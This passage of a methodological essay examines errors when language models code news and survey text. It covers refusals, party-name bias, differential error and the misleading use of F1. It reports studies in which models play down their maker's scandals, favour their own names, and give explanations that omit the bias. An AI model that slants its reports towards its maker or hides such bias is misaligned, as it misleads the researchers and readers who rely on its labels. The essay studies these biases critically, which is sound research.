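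Google's PaLM 2 often refused to identify the framing of 1,301 headlines about gun violence. Without definitions of the categories in the prompt, it gave a usable label for 40% of the headlines and was right on 62% of those. With definitions, it was right on 76% of the headlines it labelled, but it labelled under 1% of them, about ten per prompt, which is too few to show that the definitions improved its accuracy.

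Models are unlikely to refuse articles at random. One with strict safety filters is more likely to refuse an article about designing a virus with AI than one about a chip company's earnings. If a model refuses 5% of articles and marks 6% of the rest as discussing extinction, the researcher has found extinction in 5.7% of all the articles. If every refused article also discusses it, the share would be 10.7%. Publishing that range, or having people code the refused articles, is safer than dropping them.

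Badly formatted answers can also make a task look harder than it is. In the survey task that Barrie and colleagues tested, the model had to return arbitrary codes, such as 48 for coronavirus and 15 for Europe, and it often returned something else. Stability improved sharply once they removed those answers. Software that permits only valid labels prevents most of these failures, though those labels should then include "unclear".

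A change in format can also shift valid labels. When Atreja and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its ratings of film reviews, the share it labelled neutral rose from 20% to 54%. Human coders had labelled 18% neutral. A researcher who added that request halfway through a project would have recorded a false shift towards neutral opinions.

### Do these error rates apply to current models?

The 31% figure comes from models that are now old, and nobody seems to have fully repeated the work with 2026 models. The closest test, *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), used GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and a smaller version of each to code messages from economics experiments for promises and the depth of players' strategic reasoning.

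Changes to the prompt's wording, formatting and framing had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's accuracy. They had marginal effects on its smaller version and larger effects on the Qwen models, in no consistent direction. The prompt's content mattered more. When coding strategic reasoning, a technical concept, the larger models did better with the full codebook than with one-line definitions. Extra reasoning by the models did not reliably help, and at the highest settings it sometimes made GPT-5.4 worse.

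Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording probably comes from prompts with little detail or from small models. This would explain Liu's results, which came from GPT-4o mini and an even smaller model. It also helps reconcile McLaren and colleagues, who rank prompt style as the least important choice, with Fang and colleagues, who call prompt design the most crucial part of getting consistent labels. Definitions and rules seem to matter a good deal, while personas and clever phrasing mostly don't.

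But the study measured accuracy only on messages that two human coders had labelled identically, which left out the hardest messages. It also did not test whether the labels would lead to the right conclusions in later analysis. Stable accuracy across prompts does not guarantee that, because two prompts can each label 85% of texts correctly but mislabel different ones.

The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same rules for rating how exposed job tasks are to AI. The average rating differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. When the ratings were used in a county-level analysis, one model's ratings produced a negative, statistically significant effect, while another's produced a positive, insignificant one.

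Researchers can also deliberately choose a configuration that produces a false result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports seven configurations that did so with an existing model. The researchers had committed in advance to repeating the analysis on the next eligible model to be released, and when they did, six of the seven false results disappeared. The success rate is uncertain with only seven cases, but the finding suggests that many such results depend on the quirks of one model.

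A tracker that uses a leading 2026 model and a detailed codebook is therefore probably less sensitive to prompt wording than the 2025 figures imply. There is less reason to think the other errors have disappeared. Among Baumann and colleagues' models, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters reduced the risk by only 5 percentage points. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, a small model from 2024 agreed with human coders about as well as much newer ones.

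The size of the collection also matters, because more texts make real differences easier to detect but also make small biases statistically significant. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, while a tracker may code hundreds of thousands. Suppose neither tabloids nor broadsheets ever discuss extinction, and a model wrongly marks 3% of tabloid articles and 4% of broadsheet articles as doing so. With 500 articles from each, chance could easily produce a difference that large. With 50,000 from each, the difference is more than eight standard errors from zero, and the tracker will report it as real.

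## Errors that favour one side of a comparison

The false difference between tabloids and broadsheets in the last example came from differential error, which occurs when the coder's error rate differs between the groups or periods that a researcher compares. Differential error distorts a comparison more than error that affects both sides equally.

If recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both groups, then

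reported gap = (recall − false-positive rate) × true gap

When error of this kind is equal across the groups being compared, it only shrinks the differences between them. The three newspapers in the earlier example stayed in the correct order, and a larger sample can make up for the smaller differences.

Suppose that 6% of tabloid articles and 4% of broadsheet articles discuss extinction, and the model finds 80% of those articles in each group. If its false-positive rate is 1% for tabloids but 5% for broadsheets, the tracker will report 5.7% for tabloids and 8.0% for broadsheets. This wrongly ranks broadsheets above tabloids, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

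### The same statement under different party names

People make this kind of error too. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (2017), Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people code 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. The researchers removed all party names, then inserted one at random or left the statement without one. One coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" while another read the same sentence with the far-right Freedom Party's name. Coders were more likely to call a statement positive if it had the Greens' name and negative if it had the Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

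In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded every statement with each of the four party names and with no name. They repeated this ten times and used the majority label. The table gives the factor by which each name multiplied the odds of a more positive label, calculated from their published coefficients. A factor of 1 means no effect.

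| Party named | People | Models | Differences between model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 | The Llama models chose "positive" more often than the GPT models or people |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 | All became more positive, but the GPT models started lower and ended up close to people |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 | The Llama models shifted most, and GPT-3.5 did not become more negative |
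| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.45 | 0.06 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o chose "negative" more often than people, by 27 and 25 percentage points |

Party names shifted the coding of both models and people in the same direction, but the names of centrist parties affected only the models. The size of the difference between models and people is harder to judge. Models code more consistently than a group of ten people, and less random variation makes the odds ratios larger even if the underlying shift is the same. The GPT models were also more negative than people when no party was named, so the 27 and 25 points are not entirely due to the Freedom Party's name.

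An earlier version of *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reported that the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for models. The published article omits that comparison and gives a figure of 14 points for the models. The larger model figure probably describes a typical borderline statement, while the smaller one averages over all 200 statements, including many whose label no party name could change.

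Even the conservative figures are large enough to make a comparison between parties unreliable. The Freedom Party's name lowered the chance of a positive label by 16 points, and identical statements would be about 30 points more likely to be labelled positive if they came from the Greens than from the Freedom Party.

GPT-4o's labels shifted in one direction when the Social Democrats' name appeared on statements it had called neutral. It changed 18% of the labels to positive and none to negative. People changed similar shares in each direction, so their changes largely cancelled out, as random errors would. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders averaged an alpha of 0.55, but it was much higher on statements carrying the Social Democrats' name (0.68) than on those carrying the Freedom Party's (0.37).

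Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, and asking them to answer as an average citizen or a poorly informed one seemed to make it slightly stronger. But when Vallejo Vera and Driggers added party names to 200 statements on mostly less divisive subjects, which party they named made no systematic difference. The models seem to rely on a party's name mainly when the party has a well-known position on the issue.

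Using that knowledge isn't always a mistake. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be generous or threatening depending on who says it. A researcher who wants the best reading of a single sentence might well want the coder to consider the speaker. In a comparison between parties, though, this is circular, because some of the measured difference comes from the model's existing associations with each party.

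### Famous speakers and quoted ones

Other names can have a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated business models 12 to 13 points higher when the prompt named Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a backer than when it named an unknown person. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, in which models that agreed in their ratings of a statement no longer did so when its source was named.

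Musk is also one of the people journalists quote most on the dangers of AI. But neither the Austrian experiment nor the one with investors used statements about AI risk, so we can't tell from them how large any such effect would be for those statements. A direct test would attribute one sentence, such as "AI could end humanity within decades", to Musk, a left-wing politician, an unknown blogger and no one, and count how often the label changes.

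Models can also mistake a quoted person's view for the writer's. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared several models, including GPT-5, with people who coded news posts about Israel and Palestine for bias. The models had trouble separating quoted speech from the author's position and relied heavily on the sentiment attached to whoever the text named. In coverage of AI, this error would affect some outlets more than others. A magazine that quotes warnings of extinction to ridicule them could have a higher share of its articles coded as alarmed than one that ignores them.

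### A better F1 and a worse comparison

The usual accuracy scores can miss errors that favour one side of a comparison because they count errors without regard to which side they affect. Suppose two newspapers each published 1,000 articles, 100 of which discuss extinction.

- Coder A misses 40 of the 100 at each newspaper and wrongly marks 40 others. Its F1 is only 0.60, but it correctly reports 10% for both newspapers.
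- Coder B finds all 200 articles and makes just 50 mistakes, all of them false positives at the first newspaper. Its F1 is 0.89, but it reports 15% for the first newspaper and 10% for the second.

Something like this happened in real data. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, compared YouTube replies to satirical news videos with replies to other news videos. People had already coded the 2,459 replies for several qualities of good debate, including rationality. Four models then coded them using five prompts. Four prompts were versions of the original codebook, and the fifth came from another project's instructions.

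Most of the 20 combinations matched the human labels on rationality for about 85% of replies, yet in all but four the share of replies labelled rational differed significantly from the human share. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 labelled too few replies rational with the original codebook and its rewordings. Models labelled more replies rational when given the other project's instructions.

Using the models' labels also changed the comparison between the two kinds of video. The human labels showed no significant relationship between satire and rationality, but every model-prompt combination produced a positive correlation. For most combinations, the correlation differed significantly from the human result. The exceptions were those that used the other project's instructions, and their F1 scores were unremarkable.

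Stolwijk and colleagues then asked whether the models' errors were independent. If 20 coders each label 85% of replies correctly and err independently, all 20 will be right on

0.85²⁰ = 4% of replies.

All 20 combinations matched the human label on about 20% of replies, which were presumably the easy ones. On the rest, they agreed with one another more than with the human coders. The simulation by Stolwijk and colleagues that best matched this pattern assumed that the models shared an interpretation of the harder replies and varied randomly around it. A majority vote of the 20 would therefore preserve the bias. The shared interpretation could sometimes be better than the human one, but it would still change the study's result.

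Choosing the combination with the best F1 did not help. Across all the qualities of debate, F1 had no significant relationship with how far a combination's correlation was from the human one. For rationality, combinations with higher F1 scores had correlations further from the human one. This last result is fairly weak evidence, because the 20 combinations came from only four models and a few closely related prompts.

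Similar problems appear in other political texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four sets of model labels all showed a higher share of anti-immigrant comments under TikTok videos from Germany's centre-right CDU/CSU than under those from the far-right AfD. Crowd workers, who coded 5,000 of the comments, found roughly equal shares across parties. Splitting the coding question into two lowered the models' figures by 7 to 10 points for every party but did not change the parties' order, so a correction that improves the overall figures may not improve the comparison between parties.

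*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined whether economic reporting in Russia links officials to good news more than to bad, and labels from different models led to opposing conclusions. The errors in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) were milder. Models working without coded examples overstated how strongly an article's tone affects its perceived ideology, but they got the direction of the effect right on partisan topics.

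### When models soften or exaggerate

Some differential error may come from training models to give socially acceptable answers. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for signs of this in three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters). The models coded tweets in six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and stance on abortion.

The models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. On hate speech, Mistral missed 5% but wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless tweets, and Qwen did almost the same. Kotte calls the first pattern leniency and the second overcorrection. A model's pattern can change with the task. On offensive language, Mistral leaned towards leniency, missing 31% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging 17% of the others.

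Zephyr labelled 43.0% of tweets as hateful, exactly the share in the reference labels, because its two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the rest. These errors would not cancel in a set with a different share of hateful tweets. If the same error rates applied to one community where 10% of tweets are hateful and another where 80% are, Zephyr would label about 28% and 60% as hateful. Equal error rates would therefore shrink a gap of 70 points to 31.

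On abortion, all three models labelled as neutral some tweets whose reference label was "against". Kotte tried three changes to the plain prompt. One described the model as committed to safety and fairness, one called it a deterministic classification function, and one asked it to reason before answering. The table gives the share of tweets that each model labelled as against abortion, compared with 67.5% in the reference labels.

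| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

None of the prompts came close to fixing the problem. The prompt to reason first helped Mistral most, but left it almost 14 points short and made Qwen worse. The prompt about safety made two of the three models worse.

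Social desirability is only one possible explanation. A small model may choose the neutral label because it doesn't recognise opposition that a tweet only implies. The three models also differ in too many ways to show that any particular kind of training caused their errors, and the abortion test had only 280 tweets. Larger models may behave differently. A tracker of AI risk discourse could still have the same problem if one side states its position bluntly and the other relies on irony or implication, because a model that labels unclear positions neutral would undercount the less direct side more.

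### Do right-leaning outlets write more about extinction?

Allaham and colleagues report existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones, counting only news articles in which GPT-4o found a negative impact of AI. Coding errors that differ between the two groups of outlets could produce that gap on their own.

If the true share is 7% for both groups and the process finds 80% of the relevant articles, correctly identified articles make up 5.6% of each group. The rest of each group's measured share must be false positives.

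- Right-biased outlets: (9.1% − 5.6%) / 93% = a false-positive rate of about 3.8%
- Left-biased outlets: (6.8% − 5.6%) / 93% = a false-positive rate of about 1.3%

The published validation cannot rule this out, because it pools all the outlets. About a quarter of the summaries that GPT-4o labelled existential in the human-coded sample were wrong. If the same is true of all 1,647 summaries with that label, and each wrong one came from a different article, about 2.5% of the 16,312 articles (range 1.3% to 3.8%) would be false positives. The sample contained only about 12 wrong existential labels, too few to compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets usefully.

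Error rates could differ between left-biased and right-biased outlets even if GPT-4o were equally accurate on individual summaries from both. It labelled each summarised harm separately, and the average article had about three. In the human-coded sample, GPT-4o wrongly applied the existential label to about 1.2% of the summaries that human coders had not labelled existential. At that rate, an article with two such summaries has a 2.3% chance of at least one false positive, and an article with four has a 4.6% chance. If right-biased outlets listed more harms per article, their articles would be more likely to contain a false positive.

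Differences in outlets' language could also skew a comparison. In the six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, right-biased American outlets often wrote about AI in culture-war terms. A warning that "woke AI will destroy our civilisation" is about politics, but a model might well label it as existential risk.

The same study also gives a reason to believe the gap is real. When right-biased outlets covered the safety of AI systems, they focused on mass harm and extinction, while left-biased outlets wrote more about weak guardrails and unreliable systems. Geography may also explain part of the difference. European outlets mentioned existential risk more often than North American ones (9.0% compared with 6.7%), and the European sample had far more articles from right-biased outlets than from left-biased ones.

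The finding may still be true, but validation by group has to rule out a difference of about 2.5 points in the false-positive rate. If recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 2.5% in both groups, the true gap is about 3 points, which is larger than the published one.

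## When a model codes text about AI and its own maker

A model's coding errors can favour its maker. The OECD's incident monitor uses OpenAI's models to select which news events to include, and some of those events involve ChatGPT. If the models missed harms involving ChatGPT slightly more often than similar harms involving Google's Gemini, the monitor would make ChatGPT look safer than it is.

A model that codes text about AI could have at least four biases, and each would distort a different comparison:

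- Favouring AI as a subject would distort a comparison between news about AI and news about, say, nuclear power.
- Favouring the model's maker would distort a comparison between AI companies.
- Favouring the model itself would distort a comparison between products, such as Claude and ChatGPT.
- Favouring text written by language models would distort a comparison between outlets that publish AI-written articles and outlets that don't.

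Researchers have looked for all four biases, but mostly by having models give advice, discuss the news or choose between two options. A codebook leaves a model less freedom than these tasks do, so the biases may be smaller when it codes text.

### Favouring AI as a subject

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, ran three experiments on 11 models. In the first, they asked the models for the five best investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. The figure ranged from 41% for investments to nearly 100% for study and start-ups. This result alone doesn't establish a bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs on a list of the best subjects to study. The prompts also asked what was best "right now", which probably encouraged fashionable answers.

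The second experiment compared the models' wage estimates with the going wage in US government records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs in the same occupations, states and industries. The models estimated each wage from the job's title, location and a few other details. On average, they overestimated wages by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and every model erred in the same direction.

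To find out how much of this came from the title, Trabelsi and colleagues swapped the titles within 495 matched pairs of jobs and left the other details alone. An AI title raised the estimated wage by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore exaggerated the real difference by

1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073, or about 7%.

In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes had awarded. Their estimates for AI programmes were about 28% more inflated than those for similar programmes in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity. The size of this effect is less certain (95% interval 13% to 46%), and about a third of the programmes had awarded no credentials in the year studied.

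The title swap is the most relevant result for coding, because rating an article's tone also means choosing a value on a scale, and the word "AI" might shift that value too. But estimating a wage from a job title requires guessing a lot of missing information, whereas an article about layoffs at a call centre contains most of what a coder needs. That leaves less room for general associations with AI to affect the rating. If such a bias affected coding, it would probably make coverage of AI look less alarmed than it is. It would distort comparisons between newspapers less, provided it was the same for all of them.

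### Playing down the maker's controversies

A company has an obvious interest in how its models describe it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them. They used 25 prompts, ranging from a plain request for a summary to a question about whether to boycott the company. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story.

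Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are more positive about everything, so Finke and Casper adjusted for both. Suppose Grok's answers average 3.2 for stories about its maker, xAI, and 2.8 for stories about other companies. If other companies' models average 2.6 for the xAI stories and 2.8 for the rest, Grok's shift towards its maker is

(3.2 − 2.8) − (2.6 − 2.8) = 0.6 points.

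Dividing by 4, the width of the scale, gives 0.15. The table's second column gives the shifts Finke and Casper found, measured this way, and the third gives the same kind of shift for the models that did the scoring.

| Company | Its models discussing stories about it | Its models scoring answers about it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.003 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.007 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | −0.005 |
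| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.001 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | +0.016 |
| Meta | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.004 |

In discussion, the first four shifts are far too large to be due to chance, while the other three are indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic's shift of 0.047 is about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, too small to notice in a single answer.

At each of the four companies, the newest model had the smallest shift, though xAI's was tied for smallest. Finke and Casper suggest that models may be becoming more impartial, that newer ones may be better at recognising a test, or that the pattern is a coincidence. Coincidence is a serious possibility because the differences between models from the same company are mostly within the margin of error.

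Anthropic's models also questioned whether a story was genuine more often when it concerned Anthropic. A keyword search found such doubts in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. A model that does this might mark a real incident in a tracker as unconfirmed.

The third column comes closest in the study to testing coding, because the scoring models applied a written rubric. None of the seven companies' models scored answers about their own maker significantly more or less favourably. For each of the four companies whose models showed a bias in discussion, the 95% interval for scoring lies entirely below the shift in discussion. A model can therefore play down its maker's scandals in conversation without showing a similar bias when it applies a rubric.

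Finke and Casper don't find this surprising, since nobody told the scoring models which model had written each answer. But the prompt named the company in the story, which is the cue this test depends on, so the result is more informative than their explanation implies. It is still only indirect evidence about how models code news, because they were scoring other models' answers. It also isn't clear which way a bias would push the scores. A model that favoured OpenAI might score a mildly critical answer about OpenAI as harsh, or a flattering one as neutral, and these errors could cancel out.

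Results for forecasts are similarly mixed. In one test from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user shows the model a tweet that criticises language models and tags an AI company, then asks how likely it is that any company will use language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The tag should not affect the answer, but Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percentage points higher when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 points lower when it tagged Google. The GPT models had no such bias.

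Claude models also gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In both studies, Claude models favoured Anthropic and Google's models did not favour Google, while OpenAI's models had a small bias in one study and none in the other. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first.

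Asking a model to explain its labels may not expose this kind of bias. On the bubble question, Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that its estimate was biased. On the tweet, its reasoning mostly didn't mention the influence.

### Favouring the model itself

A model's own name can have a very large effect on a simple task. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each word in a list of positive and negative words. When accessed through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly paired their own names with words like "love" and their rivals' names with words like "war". Between 87% and 98% of the pairings favoured the model's own name, where 50% would be neutral.

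These percentages measure how consistent the model's preference is, not how strong it is. The model has to choose a name for every word, so a slight preference that consistently decides the choice produces the same 98% as an overwhelming one.

GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers used the API, the connection through which programs send texts to a model. It favoured its own name on 51% to 53% of words, probably because the website adds a hidden instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT and the API does not. When the researchers added a similar line to the API prompt, the share rose to between 91% and 94%. When the line instead identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the model favoured Gemini over GPT in more than 99% of pairings. But Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no preference between the two when told that it was ChatGPT.

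Most large coding projects use an API, so the model may lack the cue that produced these results. A researcher who tests a codebook on the website and then runs it through the API could be testing a different bias from the one that affects the data. Leaving the model's name out of the prompt is a simple precaution, but it won't always be enough. In Finke and Casper's study, which also used an API, the output of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes included an unprompted statement that Anthropic had made them.

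Scoring texts with a model's name attached is more like coding than pairing words is. Betley and colleagues had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, tools in which a model works through files and writes software, score texts in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet credited the texts to different models, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code gave higher scores to texts credited to Claude Opus 3 than to those credited to GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. Both also gave higher scores to texts credited to more capable models, so a model's reputation may explain some of the effect of its name. Telling the tools to rate fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

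Two other tests found less favouritism. For *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude and Codex graded 25 short programs that the researchers had randomly credited to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Neither gave meaningfully higher grades to programs credited to its own company. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a similar check with conversation transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the safety report on that model, crediting a transcript to Claude shifted the ratings of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a measurable bias.

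This may be partly because a program's quality is easier to judge than an open-ended answer's, so the name has less influence. If so, a model's name is more likely to affect coding in a vague category such as "irresponsible use of AI" than in a precise one such as "mentions a lawsuit".

### Favouring text written by models

Finke and Casper cite an estimate that language models at least partly wrote about 9% of online news articles in 2025. A coder biased towards model-written text would treat those articles differently from the rest.

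The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment on "AI–AI bias" by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. The same models then chose between each of these and a human-written description. For products, they chose the model-written description much more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 had written it, the models chose it 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time.

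This could mean that each model favours its own writing, or that all of them like the same style. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to separate the two. With five writers and five choosers there are 25 pairings, and in five of them the same model does both jobs. The own-model premium is the average for those five pairings minus the average for the other 20. For products it was

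78.8% − 77.5% = 1.3 percentage points.

The premium was −1.0 points for papers and +5.4 for films. Combining all three gave 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data do not clearly show that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. This does not affect the original finding that models share a preference for model-written text.

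Žatuchin did find a large premium of 14.8 points in another experiment, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. But the passage a model had written contained its own answer to the question, so the model may have favoured that passage because it matched the answer the model would have given anyway.

Choosing the better of two product descriptions is a different task from deciding whether an article mentions extinction, and the five models are now old. The effect on a tracker also depends on how much model-written text it contains. Suppose a coder applied a label 10 percentage points more often to model-written articles than to otherwise identical human ones. In a collection where 9% of articles were model-written, the label's overall share would rise by 0.9 points. For an outlet that wrote half its articles with AI,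 it would rise by 5 points, creating a false difference from an outlet that used none.

When a model compares two texts, such as to choose the more alarmed of two articles, the order of the texts may be a bigger problem than who wrote them. In the typical run for which Laurito and colleagues recorded the order, about 40% of the choices depended on which description came first. They had each pair judged in both orders, and it is sensible to do the same when coding.

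### The missing test of coding

None of these studies had models from several makers code news about AI companies with a codebook and then compared the results with human labels. A direct test would do this and also change only the company's name in each article, much as the Austrian experiment changed only the party's name. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The available evidence is a handful of scoring tests and one small check of ordinary coding. In that check, Trabelsi and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to decide which job titles involved AI, and an expert who could not see the model's labels agreed with 190 of 200 (95%). The researchers had already dropped titles the model was unsure about, so this is good evidence only for clear cases. The check also covered only topic, and a model that reliably recognises a text about AI may still be biased when it codes the text's stance or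 the severity of a harm.

Finke and Casper's preparation for their study shows why the missing test would be useful. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score news items for how much they could damage each company's reputation, including 755 items about Google. The average was 3.9 out of 10 for Google, 3.7 for OpenAI, 5.0 for Meta and 6.0 for xAI. These scores may well be fair, and Finke and Casper used them only to select stories. But if a tracker published them as a ranking of companies, readers would want to know whether Claude or a person would have given Google a similar score.

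Finke and Casper advise researchers annotating politically charged topics to use models from more than one company, or no models at all. Comparing models can expose favouritism towards a maker, since Claude and Grok have no obvious reason to favour the same company. It is much less useful for detecting a bias that all models share, such as the inflated salary estimates for AI jobs. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as wage records or careful human coding, can expose that kind of error.

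### What Claude users worry about

Anthropic has already published figures on AI risk that its own model produced. For *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Claude interviewed people about their hopes and fears for AI, then coded their answers. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account on Claude's website, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude asked a fixed list of questions, with follow-ups that depended on the answers.

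The concerns came from answers to a question about whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. The table lists the six most common concerns and existential risk, the least common of the 13 main categories.

| Concern | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy (losing skills by relying on AI) | 16.3% |
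| Governance | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Existential risk | 6.7% |

Claude could label one person with several concerns, and the average was 2.3 per person. The category shares therefore add up to more than 200%, and existential risk makes up only about 3% of all concerns raised. If Claude had recorded only each person's main concern, as it did for their hopes, the figures could have looked very different. Anthropic notes that unreliability often came up alongside other concerns rather than as the main one.

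The existential risk category covers AI that is uncontrollable, superintelligent or misaligned with humanity, as well as extinction. It would include someone who fears losing control of AI but expects everyone to survive, and it might miss someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a deadly virus, because bioweapons come under malicious use. The 6.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people worry about extinction.

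The result for unreliability depended on the question. In a separate analysis, Claude looked for people who discussed unreliable AI as an obstacle to good decisions anywhere in the interview, and the share rose from 26.7% to 37%. Both figures could be correct, but a headline that quoted either one without its definition would mislead readers.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Anthropic illustrates concern about misinformation, a category defined by deepfakes and propaganda, with a person's complaint that an often-wrong assistant imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". The complaint fits unreliability better, because the definition of that category includes the burden of checking AI's answers. The person may have received both labels, and one odd example isn't enough to tell how common such cases are.

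Anthropic removed the names of other companies' AI products from the answers but left Claude's in. A published complaint about an unnamed assistant could be about ChatGPT or Gemini, so readers can't use the quotes to compare products. If the redaction came before the coding, Claude coded text that included its own name but not its rivals', and any bias linked to a product's name could have affected only the answers that mentioned Claude.

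Anthropic's account of the study gives no figure for agreement between Claude's labels and human ones, and refers readers to an appendix for more on its methods. People reviewed the quotes before publication to remove identifying details. In an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic had three people check the labels on 100 conversations. They agreed with Claude on 84% to 94% of the labels, depending on the question.

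Similar figures for the interviews would help with the common concerns but not with existential risk, because raw agreement is a poor measure of accuracy for a rare category. Readers need the precision and recall for each concern, but a random sample of 100 interviews would contain only about seven that Claude had labelled as existential risk.

### Who answered, who asked and who coded

Even with perfect coding, 6.7% would not be an estimate of the share of people worldwide who worry about existential risk. The respondents were Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it and were willing to spend time talking about it. Nearly half were from North America or Western Europe.

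In Anthropic's representative survey of 51,993 Americans, 64% chose job loss from a fixed list of possible harms, whereas about 25% of the North Americans in the interviews raised jobs or the economy. Claude users may be less worried about work, but a list also reminds people of harms they would not have thought to mention. Because the studies differ in both sample and question, comparing them cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

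The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. Claude asked about people's hopes first, then about anything that might conflict with those hopes. Anthropic acknowledges that this order could have made the interviews more positive and that people may have put in less effort by the end. The wording also steers people towards threats to their own plans, which may have led them to mention unreliability more and extinction less.

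Claude's follow-up questions could have had a similar effect if it asked for more detail about some worries than others. People may also be politer about a product when it is interviewing them. One respondent addressed the interviewer as "you" while describing how they had lost a friend by confiding in Claude, so at least some people felt they were talking to the product they were criticising. Perhaps others spoke more freely than they would have to a person. Recoding the transcripts would not reveal these effects, because they would already have shaped what people said. Anthropic would have to measure them by randomly assigning some respondents to a human interviewer or another company's model.

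Coding error comes on top of both problems. If 4% of respondents actually raised existential risk, and Claude found 80% of them but also wrongly labelled 3.6% of everyone else, the published figure would be 6.7%. It would also be 6.7% if 8% raised it and Claude again found 80% of them but wrongly labelled only 0.3% of everyone else. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the error rates are published too.

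It is also unclear whether a bias towards Anthropic would raise or lower the figure. Fear of extinction reflects badly on AI companies, so a biased model might code it less often. But Anthropic warns about catastrophic risks, and a model influenced by its views might find the concern more often than a neutral coder would.

Errors of this kind matter most when Anthropic compares groups. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that people whose jobs are more exposed to AI worry more about losing them. This is quite plausible, but in the main study Claude coded both people's occupations and their worries from the same interviews. When someone says more about their work, Claude can identify their occupation more easily and has more text in which to find a worry about jobs. If the follow-up used the same labels and people in exposed jobs talked more about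 their work, this could explain some of the reported difference.

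## Changes in models and language over time

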